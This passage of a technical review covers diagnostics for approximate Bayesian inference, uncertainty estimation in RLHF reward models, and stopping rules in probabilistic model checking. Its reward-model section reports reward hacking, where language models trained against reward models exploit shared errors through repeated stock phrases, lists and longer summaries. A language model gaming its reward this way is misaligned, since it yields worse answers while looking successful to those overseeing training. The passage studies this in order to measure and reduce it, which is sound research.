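A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes the original test for every parameter. The true value and the draws come independently from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) detect this failure by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters. They recommend the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the data at a given parameter value. The true parameters usually give the data a higher likelihood than random draws from the prior do, so the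 ranks are far from uniform. In an example with two unknowns, ranking the likelihood revealed the problem after a handful of simulations.

A fit that has correct marginals but misses the correlations also passes if the user ranks each parameter separately. In another of Modrák and colleagues' examples, ranking the likelihood or the parameters' sum, difference or product revealed the error. A user concerned about errors in the joint distribution should therefore rank a quantity that depends on both parameters.

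Modrák and colleagues proved that for any wrong posterior, some quantity fails the test. Their proof uses the ratio of the exact posterior density to the computed one, which nobody can calculate without the exact posterior. The likelihood is a practical but weaker substitute. When a program ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

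Even with a good choice of quantity, the histogram averages over all the data sets that the prior makes plausible. Ranks that are too low for some data sets can cancel ranks that are too high for others. A serious error can also be too rare to show up. Suppose a method's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time for 98% of data sets, but only 49% of the time for the other 2%. The average coverage is 94.1%, and with 500 simulations the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the method would appear to pass. If the real data resemble the bad 2%, the interval is about as likely to miss the true value as to contain it.

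Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) report a case of this in *Posterior SBC*. Their model had 50 groups with five observations each, and they wrote it in the two equivalent ways that made such a difference to the eight-schools model. In 500 simulations from the prior, neither version showed a problem. They then tested the inference for particular data sets. When the groups differed greatly, the rewritten version gave tails that were too thin for the overall mean and for the spread between groups. When the groups were nearly identical, the original version overestimated the spread. R-hat and divergent transitions had also produced warnings, but these did not show the size or direction of the error.

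To focus the test on the real data, Säilynoja and colleagues draw parameters from the computed posterior instead of the prior. They simulate a second data set from each draw, then infer the parameters again from the real and simulated data together. If inference is exact, the ranks of the original draws among the new posterior draws are still uniform. The extra computation is negligible for neural networks trained to output posteriors directly, which have no convergence diagnostics like those for Markov chains.

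The starting draws now come from the method under test. A sampler that never leaves one region stays consistent as data are added, although Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely for biased inference. Its first and later draws all come from that region, so if it samples correctly there, the ranks are uniform, just as they would be if the prior had excluded the failure region. Repeating the test with starting draws from the prior can reveal that the sampler missed the failure region.

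A failed test can also mislead. Cai and colleagues found that, in a one-variable Gaussian model, even exact inference was generally miscalibrated under another variant that starts from posterior draws.

### Bounding the normalising constant from both sides

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log of the normalising constant Z, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, estimate Z from above and below.

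The lower estimate comes from annealed importance sampling. Each run starts with a draw from the prior and moves it through a series of distributions proportional to

prior × likelihood^β,

with β rising from 0 to 1. At each stage, the program updates an importance weight and applies a Markov chain step. The average final weight equals Z, but most runs give a weight below Z and a few give a very large one. On the log scale, the chance of overestimating by more than b nats is less than e^(−b), so the chance of being more than 3 nats too high is below 5%. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below log Z.

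An upper estimate is harder because it has to rule out undiscovered probability mass. Simulated data make one possible because the parameters that generated the data are an exact posterior draw, as in simulation-based calibration. Running the same series backwards from that draw to the prior gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. The reciprocal is an upper estimate of Z, and the chance that it is more than b nats too low is again less than e^(−b). If the forward and backward estimates are close, log Z is very unlikely to be more than a few nats from either.

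The gap between them also measures the quality of the forward run's final draws. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved that the average gap is at least the sum of the KL divergences KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q), where q is the distribution of those draws and p is the exact posterior. The result covers annealed importance sampling and similar sequential methods but does not directly apply to an ordinary Markov chain.

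They compared this bound with the exact divergence on 7-by-7 grids. On a grid whose regions were separated by a deep barrier, the divergence was 1.085 and the bound was 1.184. On an easy grid, the divergence was 0.005 and the bound was 0.07, which was more than ten times too large but still small enough to show that the sampler was working well.

A gap small enough for estimating log Z can be too large for estimating the probability of a rare failure. The 2015 paper treats agreement to within about 1 nat as enough to settle log Z. Suppose the posterior gives a failure region a probability of 5%, but 0.01% of the draws land in it. The estimate is then 500 times too low, yet the two divergences add up to only 0.31 nats.

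With real data, the user usually has no exact draw from which to start the backward run. If the run starts from an approximate draw instead, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and it may be too low if the sampler missed an important mode. Both estimates could then agree on the wrong value. In their 2016 paper, Grosse and colleagues propose estimating the model's general settings from the real data, simulating similar data sets and measuring the gap on those. The user then checks that the forward estimate levels off at a similar rate on the real and simulated data. Grosse and colleagues describe this last step as a heuristic, so the bound is proved only for the simulated data.

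Some models allow a guaranteed upper bound on the real problem. *Quantifying the remaining search space in analogue optimisation* (2026) lists several for Ising models, which are networks of two-state variables that interact in pairs. It derives another by summing out one variable at a time and replacing the resulting awkward term with a quadratic upper bound. These bounds need no simulated data, but they vary in tightness and in how much computation they take.

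### Stein discrepancies

A Stein discrepancy compares a set of draws with the exact posterior without using the normalising constant. It depends on the posterior density p only through the slope of its logarithm, s(x) = d log p(x)/dx, which statisticians call the score. If x comes from p, then for any smooth function f that satisfies certain conditions at the boundaries,

E[ s(x) f(x) + f′(x) ] = 0.

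If x comes from another distribution q, the average is usually not zero. The discrepancy is the largest absolute value that this average takes over a chosen class of functions. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) uses a class for which a formula over pairs of draws can estimate the discrepancy. The user can therefore apply the test to the real posterior, whatever method produced the draws.

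However, the slope of the log density carries almost no information about how much probability each region has. Multiplying the density throughout a region by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the slope unchanged. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) worked out the consequences for two separated peaks in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*.

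Suppose p has two equally probable Gaussian peaks, at −6 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the sampler has found only the one at −6. The slopes of log p and log q differ by about 6 × 10^−31 at the centre of that peak. They differ noticeably only around 0 and above, and only one draw in a billion from q is above 0. Half the average squared difference, written J, is 5.5 × 10^−8. If the functions f have a mean square of at most 1 under q, the discrepancy cannot exceed √(2J), or 0.00033. On the same scale, shifting a standard Gaussian by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a discrepancy of 0.1, about 300 times the limit for missing half the distribution. If the missing peak held 99.9% of the probability, the limit would still be only 0.0018.

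Incorrect weights between the regions are equally hard to detect. If one of four chains settles in a failure region, the pooled draws give that region a probability of 25%, whatever its true probability. A Stein discrepancy is still close to zero as long as the draws within each region are distributed correctly. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) describes the same problem in a procedure that picks a small representative set from a larger sample. In its example, about half the selected points came from each peak, although the target's weights were unequal.

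In theory, some versions of the kernel Stein discrepancy can detect that a sample underrepresents one of the target distribution's peaks, given enough draws. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) uses a version that converges to zero only if the sample converges to the target distribution. But *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found that detecting an underrepresented peak takes more draws when the peaks are further apart.

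*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that using higher derivatives does not help. Two other changes are more promising. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) applies the same random moves to the draws and the target before comparing them. This reveals incorrect weights if the moves carry points between the regions, so the moves must be able to reach the region the draws missed. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives more weight to places where the density is low, which makes the discrepancy more sensitive to the proportions.

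### Couplings

Couplings limit how far a Markov chain can be from its target after a given number of steps. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, run two copies of the same sampler, with one L steps ahead of the other. The copies share random numbers in a way that lets them land on exactly the same state, although each copy by itself behaves like an ordinary chain. After they meet, they stay together. If they meet at step τ of the leading chain, the total variation distance between the chain's distribution at step t and the target is at most

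E[ max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉) ],

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up. The distance to the target is at most the sum of the distances between the chain's distributions at steps t, t + L, t + 2L and so on, and each of these is at most the chance that the two copies have not yet met.

For example, take L = 100 and t = 400. If 990 of 1,000 pairs have met by step 500 and the other ten meet during the next 100 steps, the estimated bound on the distance is 0.01. An error of that size is small for an event with a probability near one half. But if the chain's distribution gives a failure a probability of 0.1%, the true probability could be as high as 1.1%.

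The proof makes three assumptions:

- The chain converges to the target in the long run.
- The chance that a pair has not yet met falls at least geometrically with time (a slower, polynomial fall can also be enough).
- The two copies stay together once they have met.

The construction of the pair guarantees the third. The second requires a mathematical argument about the particular sampler, and such an argument is available only in some cases.

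Even when the assumptions hold, the user has to estimate the average from a limited number of pairs. Biswas and colleagues tested a target with equal peaks at −4 and 4, starting their chains near 10. With a lag of 1, all of the first 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer peak, and the estimated bound was misleadingly low. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, one copy sometimes crossed to the other peak before the pair met, and the estimate changed greatly. With a lag of 18,000, all three sample sizes gave similar bounds, because the first copy had time to visit both peaks before the second started.

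A few rare pairs can determine the whole bound. Suppose one pair in 2,000 separates and takes 100,000 steps to meet. With a lag of 1, those pairs alone add about 50 to the bound at early steps. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the correct bound is uninformative. But a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 61% chance of including no such pair, and the estimated bound would then look excellent. Biswas and colleagues recommend increasing the lag until the bound at step 0 is close to 1.

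Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, extended the approach to KL divergence and related measures. They give each chain an importance weight based on its starting point and average the weights of two chains when they meet. The more uneven the weights remain, the larger the bound. The method needs no lag, and the weights can also correct the estimates. But its bounds hold only as the number of chains grows without limit, and they are looser than earlier coupling bounds on total variation. With a finite number of chains, they can still miss a failure region that the starting distribution almost never reaches.

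### Exact answers on small versions

The most direct test is to shrink the problem until the exact answer can be calculated, then compare the approximate answer with it. This comparison can measure the error in any quantity the user cares about, including the relative error in the estimated probability of a rare failure, and it has no sampling error if the approximate method is deterministic. However, the result applies only to the small version of the problem.

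The error can grow very quickly as the system gets larger. Suppose a power failure that stops every pump has a probability of 0.1%, and each pump also fails by itself 1% of the time. Suppose an approximation has the correct marginals but treats the pumps as independent.

| Number of pumps | Exact chance that all fail | Approximate chance | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.110% | 0.012% | 9 |
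| 3 | 0.100% | 0.00013% | 750 |
| 4 | 0.100% | 0.0000015% | 69,000 |

If an engineer tested the two-pump system and then multiplied every estimate by ten to be safe, the estimate for four pumps would still be almost 7,000 times too low.

A small version of a model is more informative if it keeps the features that make the large one difficult. For instance, Murphy and colleagues' small medical network oscillated like the large one once they made its diseases rare. Comparing at several sizes can also show whether the error is growing, although it cannot rule out a sudden change beyond the largest size tested. The extended message-passing method, for example, fell short of exact answers only on the largest of the four power grids it was tested on.

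When the full problem is too large to solve exactly, people often compare several approximate algorithms instead. Grosse and colleagues (2015) report that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

The table assumes that the user runs each test as described above, with enough simulations or draws for the error in question.

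| Test | Intervals too narrow | Lost correlations | Missed region or wrong weights between regions | Applies to the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration from the prior | Detects them on average | Detects them if the ranked quantity depends on several variables | Detects them if they affect enough of the simulated data sets | Only as an average over plausible data |
| Simulation-based calibration from the computed posterior | Usually detects them | Can detect them with a suitable quantity | Misses a region that the sampler never enters | Yes |
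| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Detects them | Detects them | Detects them if the gap is small enough to exclude the error | Usually only by analogy with simulated data |
| Stein discrepancy | Detects them | Detects them | Usually misses them when regions are far apart | Yes |
| Coupled chains | Detects those caused by stopping too early | Detects those caused by stopping too early | Misses them if no pair separates during the experiment | Yes |
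| Exact answer on a small version | Detects them | Detects them | Detects them | Only by extrapolation |

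## Uncertainty in reward models

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, so errors in the scores can lead to errors in its behaviour. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of each score, most often by training a group of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. But all the reward models can give similar scores that are far too high, much as several Markov chains can give similar estimates after missing the same region of the distribution.

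### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The training data consist of comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, and chooses the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two rewards into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If one response scores one point higher than the other, the modelled probability that a person chooses it is 73%, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the other one.

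Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so adding three points to the reward for every response to a prompt changes nothing. This causes a problem when a developer compares several reward models, because two models could agree about every comparison while one scores all the responses three points higher. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, even though the models agree on everything the data can determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

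### Why optimisation finds the errors

Developers commonly use a reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the program returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to raise the expected predicted reward, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. Both methods favour responses with high predicted rewards, and a predicted reward can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

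Suppose true quality and the reward model's error vary independently between responses, each with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Of 16 responses, the one with the highest predicted reward then scores about 2.5 points above average, but only about 1.25 of those points reflect higher true quality, and the rest are error.

Rare errors are a greater problem. If a reward model is accurate on 99% of responses and scores the other 1% far too high, a test on random responses will find little wrong with it. But best-of-100 sampling will return one of the overscored responses 63% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the importance sampler in the pump example, but unlike a risk estimate, an optimised system does worse when the draws include the rare case.

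*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the trained language model repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger reference model scored it −0.9. During training, the predicted reward kept rising after the reference reward had begun to collapse.

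### Approximating the posterior

Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit the same comparisons but give different rewards to unfamiliar responses. The posterior over those parameters would describe this uncertainty, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Most methods therefore treat only a small part of the network as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares the Laplace approximation, dropout and two kinds of ensemble.

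The Laplace approximation is easiest to follow for a linear head, the final layer that turns the network's representation z of a prompt and response into a reward θᵀz. The rest of the network stays fixed, and the head's weights θ have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ.

1. Find the mode of the posterior, θ*, by minimising the training loss plus a penalty on large weights.
2. Compute the Hessian, which measures how sharply the log posterior curves at the mode:

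   H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability of the person's choice.
3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹.
4. For a new response, report the reward θ*ᵀz with a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The reported spread is large when z points in a direction along which the training pairs rarely differed. The weight w is 0.25 for an even comparison and close to zero for a one-sided one, because a choice that was almost certain in advance gives little information about θ.

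The weights change whenever θ changes, so a developer who keeps adding data has to recompute the whole sum. Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* omits the weights, which amounts to setting every w to 1. Consider 1,000 comparisons that differ by one unit in a single feature, each with a fitted probability of 95%. If the prior has little influence, the weighted Hessian gives a standard deviation of 0.145 and the unweighted one gives 0.032, which is 4.6 times too small. If every fitted probability were 50%, the unweighted result would still be too small by a factor of two. Multiplying all the standard deviations by one constant cannot correct this, because the error depends on how one-sided the comparisons were in each direction. For this method, *RewardUQ* multiplies them by 0.5, which makes the intervals even narrower.

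An ensemble has a weaker connection to the posterior. *RewardUQ* trains either 20 small heads on a fixed network or eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the network's layers. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the members' rewards. The members differ because their training started from different random values. With a linear head and a penalty on large weights, the loss has only one minimum, so every member trained to convergence would end at the same point. The ensemble's standard deviation would then be zero, while the posterior would still have the spread given by its curvature. Nonlinear members can settle at different minima, but their spread may not match the posterior's. *RewardUQ* preserves some diversity with a term that keeps each head near its random starting values, although its search over settings turned this term off for two of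 the ten base models.

Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units. *RewardUQ* repeats the prediction with 20 random subsets and measures the spread of the predictions. This can be interpreted as variational inference, but the spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses. *RewardUQ* tried 1%, 5% and 10%.

Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample the head's posterior without assuming a Gaussian shape. Earlier Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer rewards from demonstrations, had to solve a decision problem repeatedly during inference. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) avoids this by using pairwise preferences, whose probabilities are quick to compute for any proposed reward function. In its comparison with the older approach, it discarded the first 10% of each chain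 and then kept every fifth draw. An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), ran 100,000 steps for each of five Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations. Agents trained on the most probable reward function beat the best demonstration on average in every game except Seaquest. The features came from a network trained beforehand, so the chains could not represent uncertainty about the features.

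Variational inference is also possible. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network that reads N example comparisons and then outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response is better than another. Their objective multiplies the KL divergence from the prior by a weight λ/N. They proved that, with a uniform prior, the best output for a single observed choice is

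Beta(1 + N/λ, 1).

When the weight λ/N is 1, the optimal distribution is Beta(2, 1), the exact posterior after one choice, with a mean of 67%. With the preferred λ of 0.1 and 16 examples, it is Beta(161, 1), with a mean of 99.4%. That would be the exact posterior after 160 identical choices, so the objective counts one choice 160 times. Loopy belief propagation also overcounts evidence, though not by design. A trained network has to fit many comparisons at once and will not reach this optimum on each of them, but the width of its distributions still depends heavily on a training setting.

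| Method | What produces the spread | Does it approximate a posterior? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain on a linear head | Draws from the posterior | Yes, for the head with fixed features, if the chain explores it fully |
| Laplace with weighted Hessian | Curvature at the mode | Yes, near one mode |
| Laplace with unweighted Hessian | Curvature with the weights omitted | Only roughly, and it is too narrow where the data dominate |
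| Variational Beta distribution | A fitted concentration | Yes if the KL weight is 1; otherwise of an altered posterior |
| Dropout | Random removal of units | Under a variational interpretation, with a width that depends on the dropout rate |
| Ensemble | Random differences in training | Not in general |

### Calibration before optimisation

*RewardUQ* tested its four methods on general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that developers had already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. It limited the adapter ensembles and dropout to models of up to 4 billion parameters because of their computing demands. The main training set, UltraFeedback, had about 62,000 comparisons, and two others had about 77,000 and 273,000. The final test used RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

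To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. This error was below 0.1 for all four methods on the two models examined in detail, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The corresponding error for the upper and lower bounds on each probability was below 0.01. Across all the models, the error in the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads at 32 billion parameters.

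The low error in the bounds is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure penalises bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so a method that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would have zero error. *RewardUQ* also selected its training settings partly by requiring low calibration errors on validation data.

The Laplace head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, and the methods that keep the network fixed benefited most from starting with a Skywork model. Larger models brought diminishing returns on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models, although small models were also slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were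 certain.

The study did not optimise a language model against any of these reward models. This was deliberate, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. The calibration results therefore apply to benchmark responses, which were not selected for high rewards.

### Early tests of ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, showed that an ensemble can be well calibrated without its members' disagreement being informative. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. All members started from the same pretrained language model but had different random final layers and different weightings of the data. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but using disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling produced a model no more accurate than one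 trained on a random selection.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth, which let them calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead.

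Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to obtain 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, all 25 had almost the same accuracy. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

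Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by an ensemble from different runs beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member had made. In one task, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data, but in roughly 50% of the model's responses after training against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

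Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves responses into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The same may happen with dropout. Shared errors also affected the evaluation. The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and evaluation with a separate language model not trained on them showed more reward hacking, meaning high rewards without better responses.

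*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces reward hacking when the members' errors average out. If the members share a bias, the ensemble converges to the language model that is optimal for the biased average reward.

### The effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an additional reward model, or "judge", contributes when errors are correlated. Suppose there are J judges, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

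σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

An average of independent judges would have an error variance of σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0.6, five judges are worth 1.47 and fifty are worth 1.64. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/0.6, or 1.67.

The judges' disagreement does not reveal this. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u, the expected disagreement is (J − 1)/J times the variance of u, regardless of c. For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the next table compares the true standard deviation of the error in the mean score with the value an analyst would get by treating the judges as independent and dividing the spread of the scores by √J.

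| Judges | Worth in independent judges | True error of the mean | Error inferred from disagreement | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 27 |

Adding judges barely reduces the error but makes the analyst much more confident. The spread itself, without dividing by √J, is about 0.63 in every row. That is closer to the right size on average, but it still cannot show which responses have a large shared error.

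Afrin and Shihab also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared error. The scores stay the same if any quantity that varies between responses is added to their true quality and subtracted from every judge's error. For example, if five judges each give long answers two extra points, the scores are equally consistent with long answers being two points better and with all five judges overrating them by two points.

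Selecting among more candidates increases the damage. Let K be the number of candidate responses and v the variance of the error in the mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overstatement of the selected response's quality is at most

√(2v log K),

plus any constant error for the prompt, which does not affect the selection. Squaring the number of candidates, for example from 16 to 256, therefore raises the limit by 41%. With ρ at 0.6, going from five judges to fifty lowers it by only about 5%, and increasing the candidates from 16 to 23 is enough to cancel that gain. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual overstatement may be smaller or grow differently. Nor does it cover reinforcement learning in general, because the language model changes in response to the scores and the assumption about the errors may stop holding.

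### How far the comparison with Markov chains goes

Like R-hat, disagreement in an ensemble cannot detect an error that all members share. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times resembles running many chains from a few starting points, and gives less diversity than pretraining several models.

However, a Markov chain would converge to the posterior if run for long enough, whereas training an ensemble for longer only brings each member closer to its own minimum.

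An error that reward models share may also be model error, which exact inference would reproduce. If the people who compared summaries tended to choose longer ones regardless of quality, an exact posterior would confidently give long summaries high rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues' data suggest that both model error and approximation error occur. The summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so the data gave some support to rewarding length. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the exact posterior might have been uncertain about them. If so, the ensemble's agreement about lists was an approximation error.

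A region that the chains have missed is fixed, and its probability limits its effect on the estimate. An optimiser, however, moves towards the responses with the largest shared overestimates, even if the original language model almost never produced them.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Measuring a shared error requires independent information about quality, such as human ratings or a checkable answer. Afrin and Shihab used maths problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Five judges scored 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge, and it also reduced the overstatement. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores clearly selected better solutions than a plain average. The language model that generated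 the solutions was small and solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger models.

In a separate test on several families of reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and its random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the judges being tested. Two references with unrelated errors would solve this, because those errors cancel in the covariance between the two sets of results. But the two references that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on maths problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so it was unclear what either reference measured there.

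They also derived a limit on the overstatement that does not assume Gaussian tails. On the maths problems, they estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of solutions, and the resulting limit was no tighter than the full range of the scores. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

### Penalising uncertainty

These uncertainty estimates may still be worth using because reward models do not share all of their errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one simple factual answer about Superman. An optimiser that avoids responses with uncertain rewards is less likely to exploit such errors.

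The usual penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the predicted reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

The average is over the distribution of possible rewards, and a smaller β gives low rewards more influence. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. For a Gaussian distribution, r̃ equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

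Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The table compares this response with one that gets 2 points from all ten.

| Rule | Two of ten object | All ten approve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Formula with β = 1 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian version with β = 1 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

Every rule except the mean penalises the disputed response, and none penalises the unanimous one, however wrong it is. The penalty can also be inaccurate, since Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance from an ensemble of five has a relative error of about 71%. With a small β, the Gaussian version can fall below the lowest score any member gave, as it does for the disputed response when β is 0.25, where it is −1.8.

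Yang and colleagues tested uncertainty penalties based on a Laplace approximation for LoRA adapters. They trained reward models with 70 million parameters on comparisons from a 7-billion-parameter reference reward model, which also judged the results. A language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When a single small reward model selected the response, the reference score eventually fell as the number of responses to choose from grew. Penalising uncertainty gave higher reference scores. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

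The design of this experiment favours uncertainty penalties, because the same reference model provided the labels and the final scores. The labels therefore had no bias that could mislead every small model without showing up in the evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached more pessimistic conclusions than an earlier study of ensembles that used artificial labels.

Banerjee and colleagues instead used the variance to strengthen the penalty for departing from the original language model wherever the reward is uncertain. They trained 80 language models with this method and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. In the combination that used an ensemble, 5% of the models trained with the method ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% of those trained without it, as judged by a separate, larger reward model.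 The method did not significantly change the average reward.

In the other six combinations, the largest reduction was from 36% to 7% and the smallest was from 48% to 41%. For these, another language model gave each response a range of scores. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and defined its midpoint as the true reward, so the errors averaged to zero. Their theory similarly assumes that errors are Gaussian, centred on zero and independent between responses, which excludes errors that responses share, such as those caused by a preference for long answers or lists.

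Hong and colleagues multiplied each reward by a learned confidence instead of subtracting a penalty. A language model trained this way solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard maths test, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the answers. The gain depended on λ, the weight in their variational objective. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 50.2%.

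## Stopping rules in probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event, such as a system ever reaching a failure state, from a mathematical model of how the system moves between states. It solves a set of equations numerically, without data or sampling, so it is not Bayesian inference. But the usual algorithm improves its estimates round by round, and for years the main tools stopped it when the estimates had nearly stopped changing and reported the result as the answer. As with belief propagation or Markov chain Monte Carlo, a stable estimate can be far from the correct value. Unlike those fields, probabilistic model checking now has several practical algorithms with proven error bounds.

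### Markov chains and decision processes

A Markov chain describes a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses the chain to draw samples, whereas in probabilistic model checking the chain is the system under study.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions, and the chosen action sets the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A controller may make the choices, or they may represent something the engineer cannot predict, such as which of two computers acts first. Safety analysts usually want the maximum probability of failure over all policies, which covers the worst case.

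Linear programming can solve this problem in polynomial time, but it tends to be slow on large models. Most tools use value iteration. It gives the failure state a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates all the states from which the outcome is still open:

x_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x_old(s′).

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′. After k rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of failing within k steps. The values therefore rise towards the highest probability of ever failing and never exceed it, so stopping too soon always understates the risk.

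### A system that rarely moves

Value iteration usually stops when no state's value has changed by more than a set tolerance since the last round. The change can be absolute or relative to the new value.

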